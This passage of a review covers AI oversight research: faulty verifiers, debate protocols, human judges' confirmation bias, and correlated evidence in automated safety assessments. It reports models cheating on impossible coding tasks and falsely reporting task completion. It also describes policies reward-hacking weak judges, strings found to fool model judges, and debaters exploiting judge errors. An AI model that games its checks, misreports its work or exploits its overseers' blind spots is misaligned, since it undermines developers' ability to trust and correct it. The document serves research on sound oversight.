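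In most of these runs, the policy still learned the trigger, and the faulty verifier came to accept every output. This was harmless because once every output contains the trigger, the faulty verifier's steps provide no training signal, while the perfect verifier's steps still reward correct answers. The policy therefore learns to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Training then behaves like a normal run with most of its steps missing, so the result looks like a delay.

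A trigger that accompanies bad answers is harder to offset because the damage happens while only some of the policy's outputs contain the trigger. During that period, every step with the faulty verifier rewards the wrong answers that come with it. Nine such steps in a row can do more damage than one trusted step can repair.

This takes a lot of trusted verdicts. A run of 500 steps with 256 outputs per step needs 12,800 if trusted verdicts are used at one step in ten, and 64,000 if they are used at one in two. For arithmetic, a program can supply them at almost no cost. With an answer key, the developer would need 3,200 or 16,000 solved questions, since each answer covers four outputs. If an expert has to read each output, even 12,800 verdicts would usually be too expensive.

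### Choosing what to check

A developer can use fewer labels by choosing which examples to label. Several methods do this for policies trained on their own majority vote. Gupta and Joshi describe one that uses the majority answer only if it passes a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the trained policy scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 after training on true answers. Two other models also matched the results of training on true answers.

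Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but software must first translate the question and answer into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. About 84.5% of the answers that passed this check were right. That was apparently enough, perhaps because translation errors have little to do with why the policy favours an answer, so the policy and the check are less likely to make the same mistake.

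Another method used true labels for 20% of the problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented collapse when the problems were selected, but not when they were random. In one study they cite, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500. Labelling a random fifth of those questions would leave roughly 21% with wrong labels, while labelling a fifth chosen only from questions the majority got wrong would leave roughly 6%. On AIME 2024, where the majority was wrong on 73% of questions, the figures would be 59% and 53%, so even perfect selection would gain little over random selection.

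In practice, selection will do worse than this because the developer doesn't know in advance which majorities are wrong. Choosing the questions with the closest votes, like filtering by confidence, misses wrong answers that nearly all outputs share, so checking a few questions at random is still useful.

Outside evidence can help even when it is poor. One method used a tool-based verifier even though only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Using the verifier to give some votes more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using it as a filter that discarded every answer it rejected made training worse. With weighting, other votes can still outweigh the verifier's mistakes, but a filter permanently removes any correct answer the verifier rejects.

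Selective checking also works for faulty tests. The study of leaky programming tests sampled 16 programs per task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

If the flaw is in a model judge, the developer can use the labels to retrain the judge. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept worthless answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Labelling these examples took no expertise. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

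## Debate protocols that allow for errors in the human judge

An output can only get a trusted label if someone can check it, and people may not have time to check every step of a long research report or a large program. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate such an output while a person, or a trusted model, judges only a small part of it.

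In papers on debate, a model called Alice defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims that together imply it. A second model, Bob, disputes one of these, Alice splits that one, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to settle. If every claim were split into ten, three rounds would produce 1,000 small claims, but the judge rules on only one. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one of the small claims must be false, and Bob wins by leading the judge to it.

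### How errors compound

Suppose an argument has 100 correct steps, all of them necessary, and the judge errs on 1% of questions. A judge who checked every step would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of making at least one mistake. If the errors are independent, taking the majority of three judgments on each step cuts the error rate per step to about 0.03% and the chance of any mistake in the argument to about 3%.

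Debate handles random errors well even without the extra votes, because the judge rules on one step instead of 100 and gets it wrong 1% of the time. It does much worse with fixed errors, where the judge always gets the same 1% of questions wrong and asking again doesn't help. Debate saves the judge's time by letting the debaters choose the question, but this also lets them steer towards the judge's errors. The chance that at least one of the 100 steps falls on a question the judge gets wrong is again 63%, and if Bob knows the judge's weaknesses, he will pick that step and defeat a correct argument. Alice can exploit the same weaknesses by supporting a false claim with a smaller false claim that the judge wrongly accepts.

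### Arguments that survive a few errors

Even with a perfect judge, Bob may fail to find the flaw in a false argument. Alice can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that Bob cannot tell which one is false, even if he knows that one must be. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob only assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and Alice has to say whether they are too high or too low. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a simpler rule. Bob can either challenge a subclaim or show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims, in which case she loses.

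In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, when no majority does. Then she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching her if he checks one of those at random. If she instead claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper could be enough to make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The sensitivity rule forbids arguments like the second one.

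Bob's chance of catching a false claim over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures how sensitive each split is. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. Three rounds with 99 subclaims per split produce about 970,000 small claims. One debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 300 debates catch it with 99% probability.

Li and colleagues treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, but an argument with some slack can also tolerate the judge's mistakes. If Alice can predict that the judge will wrongly dismiss a few of her papers, she can concede those and win with the rest. Slack does not help when the judge wrongly accepts enough papers to create a false majority.

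### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes tolerance for the judge's mistakes into the rules. Irving, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule R that marks certain questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. He can't mark too many:

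$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x)=1\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where μ is a distribution over questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice then wins if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

False claims lose because Bob can mark exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and fill in the right answers. By assumption, these questions are few enough to fit within his limit, so the debate then proceeds as if the judge were perfect.

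But Bob can use the same power against correct verdicts. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100 of them. The argument with 100 necessary steps always loses, because Bob needs to overturn only one step. An argument that needs a majority of 201 pieces of evidence, each resting on a different question, survives, because Bob can overturn only 100, which leaves a majority of 101. Irving's rule therefore replaces false positives with false negatives, rejecting true claims that lack enough redundant support.

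A rule that covers every possible question is too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters have seen the main question, and asking Cliff whether to reject each smaller question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every answer keeps the rule consistent. The developer can test whether Cliff rejects too often, without human verdicts, by sampling questions from μ. If Cliff rejects none of 300 sampled questions, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that the rejection rate is below 1%. But Cliff has to work out which questions to reject before the debate has reached them. Irving thinks this could be very hard and doesn't yet have a solution.

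### Which distribution the limit uses

The limit on Bob depends on μ, and Irving points out that μ could be either of two very different distributions. The natural distribution consists of the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution consists of the questions trained debaters bring to the judge.

Suppose people are always wrong about one obscure topic, which accounts for one natural question in 1,000, and right about everything else. If the debaters learn to take half their questions from that topic, the judge is right on 99.9% of natural questions but only 50% of the questions the debaters ask.

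If ε is 1% and the limit applies to the natural distribution, Bob can mark the whole topic, so Alice can't exploit the judge's errors there. But he can do the same to any rare topic, even one that people understand well. If the developer uses the induced distribution, Bob can no longer mark a whole topic that comes up often. The assumption about the judge then has to hold for the questions that debaters choose in order to win, and in this example it fails badly. However, developers can observe the induced distribution, whereas they may not know the natural one.

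Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, objected in a comment that useful arguments might rarely succeed under the rule. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that always correctly determines whether a computer program will eventually stop, and giving every program equal weight. If Alice makes a claim about one program but can't prove it herself, Bob can overrule every relevant answer from the oracle, because those answers concern a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice then loses even though the oracle never errs. A claim in a new field of research could fail for the same reason if few ordinary questions bear on it. Irving's reply in that discussion did not address the analogy.

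Dai also asked how to measure ε on questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers to compare with, provided the developer knows μ. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work and then lower it a little, which Irving conceded "isn't amazing". This finds the largest error rate the protocol can allow for while remaining useful, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

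Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that human error needed a much more complex theory. Tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people make directed and predictable ones. If debaters can cause mistakes as well as find them, ε depends partly on the debaters and may rise during training.

### Confirmation bias in human judges

Knowing a usually reliable model's answer is one source of directed error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools,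 they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the research questions ended at 73% and those without them at 74%, so on average neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though more so when it was right. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation.

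Better guidance might have helped, because experts who reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment also had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing that answer first.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, which came closer to debate, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also saw one short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

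Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, participants who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, although harder questions could also explain the longer conversations. If participants did defer, they accepted the model's right and wrong answers alike when they didn't know the answer, so their J would have been zero on the questions for which a developer most needs oversight.

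### Debates with human and model judges

Human judges did better in a larger experiment with full debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another copy argued for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the broader topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned statement and the judge could question the model.

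| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several people | Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Several people | Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

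All the changes are statistically significant except those for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4. However, a single human judge's verdicts would be a weak training reward. A judge who picks the true statement 57.6% of the time has a J of about 0.15, and the weighted vote raises that to about 0.31.

When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate did not correct it, and accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. When the instructed belief was true, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Part of this may be obedience to the instruction. Discussion among three copies of the model did not help either. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often (25.8% of the time) than wrong ones (17.7%). In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up right answers less often (18.7%) than wrong ones (25.8%).

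### Training the debaters

Carro and colleagues' debaters had not trained against their judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests the effect of such training. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on every solution, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned 1 − r.

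Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, even though the judge's score was an average of eight verdicts. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic, which matters more than the higher peak to a developer without an answer key.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also restricted what the critic could explain. Such a limit works only against a bias that the developer has already noticed.

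Debate also needs a critic that knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way of labelling rewards. Carro and colleagues report that it finds a benefit only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about tests on code and logic, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. It recommends checking whether the judge verifies the answer after reading a critique or simply believes the critique. A judge who simply believes it would repeat the mistake of Recchia and colleagues' participants, trusting the critic as they trusted GPT-4.

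### Adding up correlated evidence

An overseer can reach correct verdicts and still be left with a false picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can influence how the judge interprets true evidence through framing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) describes a related problem that can arise without a dishonest debater.

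One plan is to have AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). For example, an agent might write ten papers that each provide evidence of safety. If the papers all rely on the same unproven theory of how AI models behave, treating them as independent makes the assessment overconfident, even if each paper is correct given its stated uncertainty.

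A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the developer starts at even odds. If the tests are independent, ten passes put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case any model would pass all ten tests. The chance of scheming is then

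$$\frac{0.9\times 0.5^{10}+0.1}{1+0.9\times 0.5^{10}+0.1}\approx 9\%.$$

More papers based on the same theory can never bring this below 9%. The ten papers carry about as much evidence as three independent ones, much like a panel with few effective votes. Dung and Mai similarly argue that using several safety techniques as backups for one another works only to the extent that the techniques don't fail together.

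Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in AI research. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also err in ways that people don't expect, rely on arguments that people can't follow, and produce too much work for anyone to trace how it connects. As evidence that current models make serious errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing a task in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still easy to catch.

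They argue that existing debate protocols do not solve the aggregation problem, because the protocols assume that the answers to small questions combine in a simple way. For example, the sensitivity rule in Li and colleagues' majority-of-papers case accounts for how many papers would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, but not for how likely the papers are to be wrong together. Alice could state the theory the papers share as a separate subclaim for Bob to challenge, but the judge would then have to say yes or no to a theory that is 90% likely to be true, and either answer loses the uncertainty.

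Irving's rule is stricter in the same example. If all ten papers depend on one question about the theory, Bob can overrule the answer, and the safety assessment fails. This prevents the overconfidence, but it would also reject any assessment that depends on a single shared premise, however well supported.

Critics of the paper doubt that people would trust AI research so readily. One commenter, replying to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, expects researchers to know that some AI work is bad and to give all of it less weight. The main harm would then be lost productivity, because millions of AI papers would count for no more than thousands of human ones. But giving each paper less weight does not fix a shared error if the number of papers keeps growing. In the example, counting each paper as half a paper raises the estimated chance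 of scheming from 0.1% to 3%, and ten more papers bring it back to 0.1%. The developer would need to limit the combined weight of all the papers that share an assumption, which requires knowing what they share.

Another commenter doubted that better aggregation methods would be enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks modeled the correlations between mortgage losses, but they estimated them from years when house prices only rose. The commenter proposed research, including by people outside the field, that questions how a problem is framed.

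In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about empirical work because he thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that scientists usually correct their mistakes, but attribute this to repeated testing. An error in a safety assessment might be discovered only after developers had deployed a dangerous model.

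One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check these studies properly. But the score would not penalise a shared mistake, because studies that repeated it would predict the original conclusions just as well.
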